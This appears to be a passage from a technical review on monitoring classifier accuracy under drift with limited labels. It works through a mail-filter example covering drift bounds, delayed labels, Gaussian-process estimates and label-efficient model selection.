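| 0.000001 | 10 percentage points | 181 items | 552 |
| 0.00001 | 100 percentage points | 18 items | about 5,500 |

The operator's 71 labels a day are enough only if accuracy can't change by more than about 1.3 points a day. The operator can't use MLDemon to check this, because the method assumes a value for Δ, how fast the data can change, and doesn't measure it. In their experiments, Ginart and colleagues set Δ to 3 divided by the length of the stream. Three of their streams broke the smoothness assumption by switching abruptly from one kind of image to another. MLDemon still did well on these, but its guarantee didn't apply.

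Attackers could break the assumption just as easily. If the 2,000 disguised messages a day start overnight, about 2% of the traffic changes at once, which is 20,000 times the middle value of Δ in the table.

The tolerance ε matters as much as Δ. A smaller ε requires more labels, in proportion to 1/ε², from a shorter window, whose length is proportional to ε/Δ. The share of items that must be labelled is therefore of order Δ/ε³, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of labels by about eight.

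Ginart and colleagues prove that no policy can do fundamentally better in the worst case. They construct a stream on which the classifier's accuracy moves randomly between two levels, 3ε above and 3ε below 50%, as fast as Δ allows. Labels from more than a few moves ago contain no information about the current level, so every policy must keep buying new ones. If the operator also chooses ε to balance label cost against error, the smallest worst-case loss is of order Δ^(1/4).

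For the mail filter, a tolerance of 0.1 is far too loose, because the attack halves recall but lowers accuracy only from 98.8% to 96.8%. With a tolerance of 0.01, the formula requires a window of more than 26,000 labels, which is over a year's budget. Hoeffding's inequality overstates the number needed here, since 500 labels are enough to measure an accuracy near 99% to within about one point. Even with a better bound, the operator learns more by tracking misses among the passed messages.

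### Waiting for an alarm

In tests, Ginart and colleagues found that buying labels only after an alarm worked better on average than buying them at regular intervals. But they also proved that buying only after an alarm has no useful worst-case guarantee, whatever alarm the operator uses.

The proof describes a stream that drifts slowly until all its inputs are identical. Any alarm based on a fixed number of recent inputs then gives a constant signal. If this signal is above the alarm's limit, the policy pays for a label on every item from then on. If it is below the limit, the policy never buys another label. The correct label for that input can then gradually change, and the accuracy estimate stays wrong for the rest of the stream. In both cases, the loss stays above a fixed amount, however small Δ is. The disguised mail is a practical example of the second case, because it leaves the scores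 almost unchanged and so triggers no labelling.

Alarms can still save time when the inputs do change. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) studies how quickly a monitor can detect that the error rate has risen above a safe level. The monitor may use unlabelled inputs to decide when to buy labels, but only labels can justify an alarm.

Cao proves that if the choice of which items to label depends only on earlier labels, the worst-case detection delay is at least about (log A)/h + 1/b items. A sets how rare false alarms must be, h measures how far the new error rate is above the safe level, and b is the share of items labelled. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even if every item has a label. The second is the wait for the next label when a change comes just after the last one. At the mail operator's rate, this wait is about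 1,400 messages, or twenty minutes. Gathering evidence from so few labels takes much longer than the minimum given by the bound.

Cao tested this on US census data, using models trained on people in California and applied to other states. The monitor bought between 0.2% and 1% of labels in normal conditions. When the inputs changed and errors rose, a policy triggered by the inputs detected the problem within about 840 to 2,230 items on average. The fastest of three policies that relied on earlier labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long.

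The results reversed when errors rose without any change in the inputs. In all 500 runs of the hardest setting, the input-triggered policy failed to detect the problem within 200,000 items. The best comparison policy failed in two runs. A hybrid that used both kinds of trigger failed in 49 because it split the budget between them.

Harmless changes also led to many label purchases. In Washington, DC, the inputs differed from California's but the model made fewer errors, yet the input trigger still led to the purchase of more than 99% of the labels. The budget limited purchases only while the data looked like California's. A mail operator would also need a hard cap, since a new office or a product launch could otherwise use up months' worth of labels.

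A drift detector may be more useful for deciding how many items to label than for deciding which ones. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that recognises household devices from their network traffic, using 3.8 million records from more than two years. Retraining on items chosen by the detector missed part of the new behaviour, because the detector kept selecting the same kinds of change. Letting the detector set the number of labels and choosing the items at random worked better. Nobody in this study was trying to evade the classifier, and an adversary would strengthen the case for random selection.

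### Labels that arrive late

MLDemon assumes that a label arrives as soon as the operator asks for it. Late labels add to the age of the estimate. In the formula for the longest gap, a delay of D items adds at most DΔ to the error. With 500 labels, a tolerance of 0.1 and Δ = 0.000001, only 0.045 of the tolerance is left for error due to age, and a delay of about 45,000 items, or eleven hours of mail, uses all of it. Beyond this point, labelling more messages within the same window no longer restores the guarantee. Even an unlimited number of labels would not be enough once the delay passed 100,000 items, or one day.

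*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) simulates the effect of delay. Its classifier predicts from survey answers whether a technology worker has sought treatment for a mental health condition. The researchers gradually weakened the link between treatment and how much the condition interferes with work, over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. The classifier's precision fell from 78% to 69%. An alarm went off whenever measured precision was more than five points below its starting value.

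| Label delay | Delay in steps | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Step 6 |
| One week | 4 | Step 10 |
| One month | 18 | None within 20 steps |
| One year | 219 | None within 20 steps |

The last two results depend on where the simulation stops. A delay only postpones the alarm, so labels that arrived a month late would have triggered it at step 24, about six weeks after the drift began, when the change was already complete. Monitoring the inputs didn't help in the meantime. Some tests raised occasional alarms, but these were as likely before the drift as during it, because the simulation changed only the relation between the answers and treatment.

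Whether a delay is long therefore depends on how quickly the data drifts. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the time the drift takes. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrive before the new pattern has replaced the old one. At 1, they reflect a mixture of both, and at 2, the pattern they reflect has already gone. In Lafrance and colleagues' simulation, the ratio is 0.2 for one-week labels, 0.9 for one-month labels and 11 for one-year labels. If the change is instantaneous, every delay is too long by this measure.

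Many real delays exceed that limit. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait for labels at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Even labels that arrive quickly may change. Amalapuram and colleagues note that verdicts from services that combine many antivirus scanners can take weeks or months to settle, so they tried waiting one, three or eleven months before adding newly labelled samples to the store of old examples that their detector repeatedly trains on. An operator who wants to measure current performance can't wait that long and has to accept that some recent labels will be wrong.

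Label delays can slow recovery from drift more than they slow its detection. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) presents a system that switches to a safe fallback when it detects possible drift and needs labels to confirm that normal operation can resume. On images of tissue samples, the longest label delay tested increased recovery time by 44%, while detection time barely changed. Raising the label budget from 1,000 to 3,000 shortened recovery time by 28%.

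Labels that all arrive equally late give the operator an accurate picture of the past, but the picture is also biased if malicious messages get their labels sooner than harmless ones, or the reverse. Prati and de Faria propose counting each item by its calibrated score until its label arrives, much as the confidence-based estimates do. In their experiments, this recovered the true recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and the false positive rate. Like other confidence-based estimates, it would overlook the disguised mail until the labels arrived.

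## How does a Gaussian process fill in missing labels?

An operator who audits the mail filter once a month has no labels for most weeks, and even the latest audit is soon out of date. A Gaussian process estimates a rate, such as the filter's recall, for every week by assuming that nearby weeks are similar. Each estimate has an error band that widens with distance from the labels. The method does not recover the true class of any particular message. The same mathematics works when "nearby" refers to scores, messages or groups of messages instead of weeks.

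### From one audit to a curve

Suppose that before any audit the operator expects recall to be about 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This expectation is the prior. An audit then finds recall of 0.86 with a standard error of 0.02. If both uncertainties follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the estimate for that week moves from the prior mean towards the audit result by the fraction

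w = 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.02²) = 0.86

This gives an estimate of 0.863 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.019. An audit's weight rises from near 0 to near 1 as its precision increases.

The audit also contains information about other weeks. A kernel, or covariance function, determines how much, because it states how strongly the values at any two points vary together. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

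k(t, t′) = s² exp(−(t − t′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here t and t′ are two weeks, s is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the correlation falls as the gap between weeks grows. With a length-scale of four weeks, recall values two weeks apart have a correlation of 0.88. The correlation falls to 0.61 at four weeks, 0.32 at six and 0.14 at eight.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. The prior mean gives their average and the kernel their covariance. Once the operator has some audits, the estimate for any week t* follows from two formulas:

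mean = m + kᵀ(K + N)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = s² − kᵀ(K + N)⁻¹k

The list y holds the audit results and m is the prior mean. K is a table of the covariances between the audited weeks. N is a noise table of the same size, with each audit's squared standard error on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The list k holds the covariances between week t* and each audited week. Inverting K + N stops nearby audits from counting as fully separate evidence when they largely repeat each other. *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems* (Kolicic, Caron and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formulas for the simpler case in which every observation is equally noisy.

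The audit results y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance. With fixed settings, the width of the error band therefore depends only on when the audits took place and how precise they were. A sudden drop in recall would move the estimate without widening the band.

### Two audits and a forecast

Suppose audits find recall of 0.90 in week 0 and 0.86 in week 4, each with a standard error of 0.02. The prior and length-scale are as before.

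For week 2, halfway between the audits, the formula gives each audit a weight of 0.50. One result is 0.02 above the prior mean and the other 0.02 below, so they cancel and the estimate is the prior mean, 0.88. The standard deviation is 0.017, which makes the 95% band about ±0.03.

For week 6, the weights are 0.85 for the recent audit and −0.16 for the older one. The older audit's weight is negative because a higher value in week 0 would imply a steeper decline by week 4, and a smooth curve continues in the same direction. The forecast is 0.86, with a 95% band of about ±0.05.

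| Week | Estimated recall | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (audit) | 0.894 | ±0.035 |
| 2 | 0.880 | ±0.034 |
| 4 (audit) | 0.866 | ±0.035 |
| 6 | 0.860 | ±0.054 |
| 8 | 0.863 | ±0.079 |
| 12 | 0.876 | ±0.097 |

The estimate for week 2 is as precise as those for the audited weeks because it draws on labels from before and after that week. An operator who wants today's performance has only earlier labels, so must forecast past the last one. Four weeks after the last audit, the uncertainty band is more than twice as wide as in week 2. Late labels make this worse because, if results take four weeks to arrive, an estimate of today's performance is always at least a four-week forecast.

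By week 12 the band is almost as wide as it was before any audit. The estimate has also risen from 0.860 to 0.876, although nobody has labelled anything since week 4, because a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean far from the data. A dashboard that plotted only the central line would therefore show a recovery that no labels support.

The audits in this example also need many labels. A standard error of 0.02 would take about 9,800 random labels from the mail the filter let through, or nearly twenty weeks of the budget. With the largest efficiency gain that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro reported, each audit would still need about 1,550 labels, or three weeks of the budget. A plain weekly audit of 500 has a standard error of about 0.09 and would reduce the prior standard deviation only from 0.050 to 0.044. A Gaussian process can pool several such audits, which helps if recall changes slowly.

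### What the kernel assumes about time

A kernel over time encodes the assumption that recall is similar in nearby weeks, and the length-scale sets how quickly that similarity fades with time. With the settings above, the change in recall from one week to the next has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The attack that cut recall from 90% to 45% would be a change of 36 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under this prior. The prior is a probabilistic version of the smooth-drift assumption, which Ginart and colleagues' MLDemon imposes as a hard limit on change per item.

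The filled-in labels also depend on the shape of the kernel. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) uses both the squared-exponential kernel and the Matérn family, which has an extra setting for roughness. The roughest common Matérn kernel, s² exp(−|t − t′| / ℓ), produces curves that are continuous but jagged. The next table applies different kernels to the same two audits.

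| Kernel | Length-scale | Week 2 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 1 week | 0.880 ± 0.096 | 0.878 ± 0.097 |
| Squared-exponential | 4 weeks | 0.880 ± 0.034 | 0.860 ± 0.054 |
| Squared-exponential | 12 weeks | 0.880 ± 0.027 | 0.870 ± 0.037 |
| Rough Matérn | 4 weeks | 0.880 ± 0.071 | 0.870 ± 0.081 |

The forecast band for week 6 ranges from ±0.04 to ±0.10, depending on an assumption about weeks that nobody audited. The usual way to choose the settings is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the observed results. This is nearly useless here, because the four settings have marginal likelihoods within about 7% of each other. An operator can't tell from two audits whether recall changes over weeks or over months.

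The information has to come from elsewhere. An operator with records from earlier years or other filters could use a method such as *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026), which learns the prior mean and covariance from past series even when their observations are sparse and irregular. The operator could also use an ensemble of Gaussian processes with different settings, weighting each by how well it has predicted new labels. Past records help only if the future changes at a similar pace, which an attacker has no reason to maintain.

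### Labels that are only yes or no

The example treats each audit result as a number with normally distributed error. That is reasonable when an audit finds dozens of misses, but not when it finds only one. In the earlier audit of 500 messages, a single miss was compatible with recall from 62% to nearly 100%, a lopsided range that no normal distribution describes well.

The standard solution is to place the Gaussian process on a hidden function f that can take any value, and convert f to a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)). An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives 0.88. Each label counts as one toss of a coin that comes up "malicious" with probability p. Applying this method to recall, with a prior about as wide as before, changes its 95% range from 0.78–0.98 to 0.74–0.95. The range is now lopsided and can never exceed 1.

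Exact formulas no longer exist for this version, so the computer has to approximate. Variational inference looks for the normal distribution closest to the true answer, while Monte Carlo methods draw many random functions that fit the labels. Computing time for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of labels, so a year's 26,000 labels would take about 140,000 times as long as one week's 500. Many systems therefore summarise the data with a small set of reference locations, called inducing points.

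Kolicic and colleagues limited the computation by keeping a rolling buffer of recent batches plus a random selection of older ones. They used a Gaussian process as the classifier itself and tested it on more than 11,000 phishing and genuine web addresses, each described by 30 features. With a buffer of 20% of the training data, it ranked a random phishing address above a random genuine one 95.5% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a neural network. Labelling only the most uncertain 10–20% of each new batch worked almost as well as labelling all of it. This is encouraging for settings where few labels are available, but the new batches were drawn at random from a fixed collection, so the test included neither drift nor an attacker.

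### Nearby scores

For calibration, the Gaussian process takes the classifier's score as its input instead of time. The kernel assumes that items with similar scores are about equally likely to be malicious, so labels at some scores provide information about nearby scores that have few labels.

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) introduced a method of this kind called GPcalib. Its prior mean is the classifier's own score, so it leaves the scores nearly unchanged when there are no labels and adjusts them only where labels disagree with them. With 1,000 labelled images, GPcalib did better than all the other calibration methods tested on nine of thirteen networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. With only two classes, however, most methods performed about equally, and on one dataset the best was isotonic regression, which fits a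 step function that never decreases. Wenger and colleagues recommend a simple method for two-class problems, which would include spam filtering. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses GPcalib as one of its supervised baselines.

A Gaussian process is more useful when the labels contain errors. Meta faces this problem when it measures how much content breaks its rules. Violations often make up less than 0.1% of content, so a classifier first picks out likely violations for human reviewers, who make mistakes. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents Theodon, a system for this from Meta's researchers.

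Theodon estimates three kinds of curve over the classifier's score. Prevalence is the share of items at each score that truly break the rules. Each reviewer also has a sensitivity curve, the share of violations that the reviewer recognises, and a specificity curve, the share of harmless items that the reviewer passes. Each curve is a Gaussian process passed through a sigmoid-type function. The prior mean is 0.5 for prevalence and 0.8 for sensitivity and specificity. Nguyen and colleagues gave the length-scale a prior concentrated around 0.1, on a score that runs from 0 to 1, because choosing the length-scale by maximum likelihood can produce very jagged curves.

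The mail reviewer described earlier wrongly labels one in every 500 harmless messages as malicious. If this reviewer recognises 90% of the malicious messages that the filter lets through, only 47% of the reviewer's "malicious" labels are correct. If a second reviewer with the same error rates independently agrees, the probability that the message is malicious rises to 99.8%. Theodon makes this kind of correction separately at each score. If the same disguise fooled both reviewers, however, their errors would not be independent, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

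Nguyen and colleagues tested Theodon on simulated data modelled on two applications at Meta, with 5,000 items, ten reviewers and three labels per item. Its curves were about as accurate as those from logistic regression, a simpler model with a fixed S-shape, except where prevalence changed quickly with the score, and its error bands contained the true curve much more often than logistic regression's. On 4,999 sentences from film reviews with three labels each, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.230 for the raw classifier, 0.136 for a majority vote of reviewers, 0.073 for logistic regression and 0.066 for Theodon. On 700 songs, a version that gave each reviewer one fixed error rate was slightly better calibrated than the full system (0.040 against 0.041), probably because there were too few labels to fit the extra curves.

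A mail operator would have to rescale the scores, because when most mail scores below 0.01, a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 0.1 treats nearly all of it as alike. Measuring distance in log-odds would separate a score of 0.001 from one of 0.01. But no rescaling can separate a disguised message from a real invoice with the same score.

The operator also needs to know whether a correction learned from old labels suits new mail. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) tests such a correction to a Gaussian process as new labels arrive, and the operator may stop the test at any time without invalidating the result. With 50 labels, the test detected a real shift in 96.3% of simulated trials, compared with 99.3% for a test where the number of labels was fixed in advance.

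### Nearby messages

Two messages with the same score can still differ in content, and a kernel over inputs can use that difference. This approach relies on the assumption that the classifier makes similar mistakes on similar items. *Operational Calibration* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents an early example, a method for neural networks working on data unlike their training data. The method corrects the network's confidence in each answer without changing the answer.

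The Gaussian process models the gap between true and stated confidence, with a prior mean of zero. If the network gives a labelled item an answer with confidence c, the observed gap is 1 − c when the answer is right and −c when it is wrong. The method measures similarity between items in the network's last hidden layer, which represents each item as a list of numbers summarising its features. It divides the items into clusters, usually tens of them, and fits a separate Gaussian process to each.

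For example, the mail filter lets through a message with a score of 0.03, so its confidence that the message is harmless is 0.97. A reviewer finds that the message is malicious, so the gap is −0.97. If this is the only label in the cluster, the Gaussian process applies 61% of the gap to a message one length-scale away, which lowers a stated confidence of 0.97 to 0.38. A last step keeps the result between 0 and 1.

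The method also chooses what to label next. It first labels the centre of each cluster, then repeatedly picks the item with the smallest value of |μ − λ| / σ, where μ is the estimated confidence, σ is its standard deviation and λ is the confidence at which acting on the answer has zero expected gain. If a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right one gains, λ is 0.9. The rule favours uncertain items for which a label could change the decision. More recently, *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) found that such selection can take less computation, because a smaller model, given a few examples in its prompt, can guide the choice of test items for a larger one.

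Li and colleagues tested their method on six tasks. The table shows how many answers had a confidence above 0.9 before and after they labelled 10% of the available items.

| New data | Labels | Confident wrong answers | Confident right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits from another source | 90 | 74 → 2.5 | 417 → 142 |
| Later film reviews | 100 | 106 → 12 | 482 → 261 |
| Photos from another collection | 500 | 1,263 → 9 | 1,314 → 424 |
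| Cropped photos | 500 | 280 → 9 | 772 → 143 |
| Photos in another style | 48 | 10 → 2 | 46 → 27 |
| Photos at reduced resolution | 500 | 137 → 40 | 801 → 554 |

On the last three tasks, retraining didn't improve accuracy even with all the available labels. With a tenth of those labels, the method removed 71% to 97% of the confident errors, but it also removed 31% to 82% of the confident right answers. On the cropped photos, the share of confident answers that were right rose from 73% to 94%, while the number of confident answers fell by 86%. A mail operator would have to send the messages without confident answers to reviewers or accept more risk.

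Part of this loss probably comes from the step that keeps confidence between 0 and 1. The method cuts off the normal distribution at those limits and takes the mean of what remains. With the published kernel, which has a variance of 1, this step lowers a stated confidence of 0.97 to 0.54 for an item far from every label. The effect shrinks as more nearby items are labeled.

With all the available items labelled, the method lowered the Brier score, the mean squared error of the confidence, on every task. The largest gain was on the photos from another collection, where accuracy had fallen from 93% to 47%. The method reduced the Brier score there from 0.474 to 0.101, while temperature scaling, which adjusts all the classifier's scores with one number, reduced it to 0.387. Li and colleagues point out that their method loses its advantage when the classifier makes the same kind of error everywhere,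 since one number is then enough.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) shows how often calibration errors differ between inputs. A filter might be overconfident about invoices and underconfident about newsletters, and the two errors could cancel in any check that groups messages by score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimate the local error by averaging the gap between outcome and stated confidence over similar items. They train a new representation that brings together items with errors in the same direction, instead of using the classifier's hidden layer. A penalty stops the representation from isolating single items, which would only reproduce the noise in their labels.

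Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied this to 48 combinations of twelve language models and four benchmarks. In 18 of them, calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worst region than overall, and these regions contained 41% of the test items on average. Correcting confidence locally reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions, while methods based on the score alone were less consistent. The approach uses kernel smoothing rather than a full Gaussian process, so it has no built-in error band to guide labelling. It may also need many labels. It recovered the true errors well in a simulation, but it was trained on 8,000 labelled items, which is sixteen weeks of the mail operator's labelling budget.

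Lee and Kim instead give each layer of the network its own kernel, so that similarity between inputs can depend on simple features as well as abstract ones. They intend their method for scarce data and for inputs that differ from the training data.

All these methods need a representation in which similar items have similar errors, and attackers try to break this pattern. As with IUPM, a malicious copy of a supplier invoice looks safe because its neighbours are harmless. If reviewers label the copy, confidence falls for real invoices too.

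### Groups of messages

An operator may care less about single messages than about which kinds of mail the filter handles badly, such as Portuguese mail with attachments from unknown senders. Twelve yes-or-no attributes define 4,096 such groups, far too many to cover with 500 labels a week. *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, 2021) proposed Attributed Accuracy Assay (AAA) for this problem. Its kernel encodes the assumption that a classifier has similar accuracy on groups with similar attributes, and the method learns from the data which attributes matter.

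An ordinary Gaussian process assumes the same noise in every group, even if one has 500 labels and another has two. AAA therefore models each group's accuracy with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. Its two parameters are the group's mean accuracy and a scale, which acts like the number of observations behind that mean. A separate Gaussian process smooths each parameter across groups.

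This alone did not work well, because the scale was similar for groups with very different numbers of labels. Piratla and colleagues added a term that ties each group's scale to its share of the labels. For groups with fewer than five labels, they also used data from the three nearest neighbouring groups. AAA takes new labels from the group whose accuracy is most uncertain.

The tests used two classifiers that identify gender in photos of faces, with 4,096 groups, and two that identify animals, with 320 groups. The table gives the squared error with 2,000 random labels, on the paper's scale. The first figure is the average over all groups, and the second is over the 50 groups where the classifier was least accurate.

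| Classifier | Same accuracy for every group | Each group separately | Ordinary Gaussian process | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, smaller training set | 5.4 / 15.0 | 7.0 / 15.6 | 7.0 / 13.2 | 4.7 / 10.4 |
| Animals, larger training set | 3.2 / 9.4 | 4.3 / 10.0 | 3.5 / 8.6 | 2.8 / 5.7 |
| Faces, trained on IMDB photos | 1.2 / 8.2 | 1.6 / 8.4 | 1.7 / 7.6 | 1.4 / 3.9 |
| Faces, trained on CelebA photos | 5.2 / 35.9 | 4.7 / 30.3 | 4.9 / 28.1 | 4.3 / 23.3 |

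AAA helped most in the weakest groups, where its error was 23% to 54% lower than that of separate estimates. Averaged over all groups, the reduction was 9% to 35%, well below the 80% average claimed in the paper's introduction. For one of the face classifiers, assuming the same accuracy everywhere gave a lower average error than AAA. Smoothing reveals little about differences between groups when those differences are small compared with the noise.

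A more recent method also borrows information across groups but uses a simpler model. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) starts with an estimate for each group that combines predictions for all its items with labels for a random sample. In its basic form, this is the average prediction for all items plus the average of label minus prediction in the sample. During the attack that left the mail filter's flags unchanged, the average score implies that 2% of mail is malicious, but the true share is 4%. A random sample of 500 messages would contain about ten disguised ones with scores near zero, which would raise the estimate by the missing two percentage points on average.

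Kawano and colleagues then pull each group's estimate towards a value predicted from all the groups. The group's own estimate gets the weight

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance of true differences between groups and d is the variance of the group's estimate. This is the same calculation as for a single audit. With σ = 0.05, a standard error of 0.02 gives a weight of 0.86, and one of 0.09 gives 0.24. In an extended version, groups share more information if they belong to the same category, such as two kinds of invoice fraud. The method improved on separate estimates both on a benchmark with 34 types of task and on people's conversations with language models. It also comes with a cross-validation score that lets an operator check whether smoothing reduces the error, which matters because smoothing adds bias in exchange for less noise.

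The labels still have to come from a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true averages were known. They sampled rejected responses about twice as often as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Adding more labels narrowed the error bands around the wrong value without removing the bias, so the 95% intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. Labels from flagged mail and user complaints have the same selection bias, and a Gaussian process would spread it to the weeks, scores and groups that nobody labelled.

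## How can a few labels choose among candidate models?

Suppose the mail operator has two finished filters, the current one and last month's, and wants to know which is better on this week's mail. Comparing the filters takes far fewer labels than measuring how good either one is. When they agree on a message, its label changes both scores by the same amount, so only messages on which they disagree can show which filter is better. The operator can find those messages without any labels by running both filters on the same mail.

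### Where the candidates disagree

If the filters disagree on 3% of messages and the better one is right on 70% of those, its accuracy is higher by 3% × (0.7 − 0.3), or 1.2 percentage points. The table shows how well different sets of labels identify the better filter, counting a tie as a failure.

| Labels | Disagreements among them | Standard error of the advantage | Chance of picking the better filter |
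|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random messages | about 3 | 1.7 points | 65% |
| 500 random messages | about 15 | 0.8 points | 92% |
| 15 random disagreements | 15 | 0.7 points | 95% |
| 100 random disagreements | 100 | 0.3 points | over 99.9% |

With 100 randomly chosen labels, the standard error of one filter's estimated advantage over the other is larger than the advantage. Labeling 100 items on which the filters disagree gives an estimate as precise as labeling about 4,000 random ones. If the operator only needs to know which filter is better, and not by how much, 15 such labels are usually enough.

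Scoring both candidates on the same items also helps when the items to label are chosen at random, because shared mistakes cancel when the models are compared. Suppose the task is harder, and both models are wrong together on another 10% of items. Testing each model on its own sample of 100 would estimate the difference with a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Testing both on one shared sample of 100 reduces this to 1.7 points, with half as many labels in total.

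Accuracy is a poor goal for a mail filter, but labels on messages where two filters disagree can also be used to compare their catches and false alarms. When only the first filter flags a message, a label of "malicious" means an extra catch for that filter and a label of "harmless" means an extra false alarm. The operator can count the two separately and weigh them as they like. These labels can't be used to calculate either filter's recall, because they leave out every message that both let through.

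### When to stop buying labels

An operator should stop labelling once the choice of model is clear. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, present a controller called PORTAL that decides which candidate to use on each batch, which items to label and when to stop labelling. They built it for image classifiers that adapt while in use. One candidate is the unchanged classifier. Another recomputes its normalisation statistics on each batch, a third averages its predictions for an image and its mirror image, and a fourth does both. An adaptation that greatly improves accuracy on one batch can badly reduce it on the next.

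PORTAL groups together items that get the same combination of answers from the candidate models. Two mail filters would give four groups: mail that both flag, mail that both pass, mail that only the first flags, and mail that only the second flags. For each group, PORTAL counts the true classes found so far. It estimates each candidate's accuracy from these counts, weighting each group by its share of the items that the chosen candidate will classify. It then uses the next label on an item from the group where that label should most improve the choice of model.

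There are two reasons to stop collecting labels. One is that the remaining labels can't change the winner. Suppose all the disagreements fall in one group, one filter has won 14 of the 20 labelled so far, and the budget allows five more labels. The other filter can then reach only 11. The probability that the leader is really better is only about 96%, so a rule that required 99% would keep collecting labels that couldn't change the choice for this batch.

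The other reason is price. Zhang and colleagues prove that any further labelling can raise expected accuracy by at most the sum, over all rivals, of

(√(d² + s²) − d) / 2

where d is the leader's estimated lead over a rival and s is the standard deviation of that lead. For a lead of 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 1.7, the most that more labels could add is 0.44 points. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.02 points, which is hardly worth an analyst's time.

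PORTAL needed far fewer labels than two other methods to reach about the same accuracy. On a standard set of corrupted images, it reached 79.3% accuracy with about 612 labels, while a method that always used its full label allowance needed 7,065 to reach 79.2%. On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, PORTAL used 86 labels, while a rule based on confidence used 393 for the same accuracy.

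The gains in accuracy depended on whether there was a harmful update to avoid. When the photographs and drawings arrived grouped by class, the fourth candidate's accuracy fell to 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged classifier and 51.3% for PORTAL. On the corrupted images, always using the fourth candidate would have given 79.7% accuracy without any labels, slightly better than PORTAL. But an operator without labels would not have known which of these two situations they were in.

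A small number of labels is not always enough to tell which of two good models is better. Zhang and colleagues took two good candidates whose ranking depended on the type of corruption and calculated how often labeling randomly chosen examples would lead to picking the worse one. After 75 labels, the probability was still 24% to 39%, depending on the corruption.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when old labels become misleading, which matters more to an operator who faces attackers. PORTAL can reuse its counts from earlier batches, so it needs fewer new labels as long as each group keeps the same mix of true classes. In a simulation, the researchers suddenly reversed that mix while leaving the candidates' answers and the size of each group unchanged. The accumulated counts still strongly favored the old choice, so the controller requested no labels, and accuracy fell from 72.2%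 to 22.5%. Reducing the old counts by a tenth with each batch brought accuracy back to 67.7%. A version that reserved some labels for periodic checks, and requested more after an unexpected result, found the right candidate again within ten batches in 92% of simulated streams.

The second result is that each additional label makes the wrong choice more likely if the labelled items differ from the rest in a way that favours the worse candidate by more than its true deficit. Suppose a new filter is 1.2 points better than the old one, but reviewers only see mail that the old filter flagged, which shifts the estimate by 2 points in the old filter's favour. By the formula in the paper, the operator picks the wrong filter 68% of the time with 100 random labels and 93% of the time with 1,000. The 2-point shift is invented, but the situation isn't unusual. If nobody labels mail that the old filter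 passed, the disguised messages that only the new filter catches don't count in its favour.

### How far back to look

Discounting old labels by a tenth per batch is a guess about how fast they go out of date. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a method for choosing from the data how far back to use labels. For each labelled item, the method subtracts one model's loss from the other's, then averages these differences over the most recent k periods. A longer window makes the average less noisy but may include older periods when the comparison came out differently.

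The operator can easily estimate the noise from the number of labels and their spread, but not the error from old data, because the current difference is unknown. Han and colleagues estimate this error by comparing each window's average with that of every shorter window inside it. If the two averages differ by more than their combined noise can explain, the method treats the excess as error from old data in the longer window. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of noise and excess. They prove that the chosen window's error is, up to a logarithmic factor, as small as that of the best window, which an operator could have chosen only by knowing how the data had changed. Unlike MLDemon's guarantee, this one doesn't require a value for Δ, the fastest possible drift.

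Suppose reviewers label 50 disagreements between the two filters each week. The current filter is right on 35 of the 50 each week for ten weeks, then on only 15 a week after an attack begins. With the settings from Han and colleagues' experiments, the method's window covers three weeks at the end of the first bad week, and the current filter still scores higher. The two filters are tied a week later, and the method switches after the third bad week. Averaging over the whole history would delay the switch by more than ten weeks. Using only the latest week would trigger the switch after the first bad week, but it would also cause more mistaken switches in quiet times.

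For more than two candidates, the method runs a knockout tournament. It pairs the models, keeps the winner of each pair and repeats until one remains. Ten candidates take nine comparisons in four rounds, all using the same labels.

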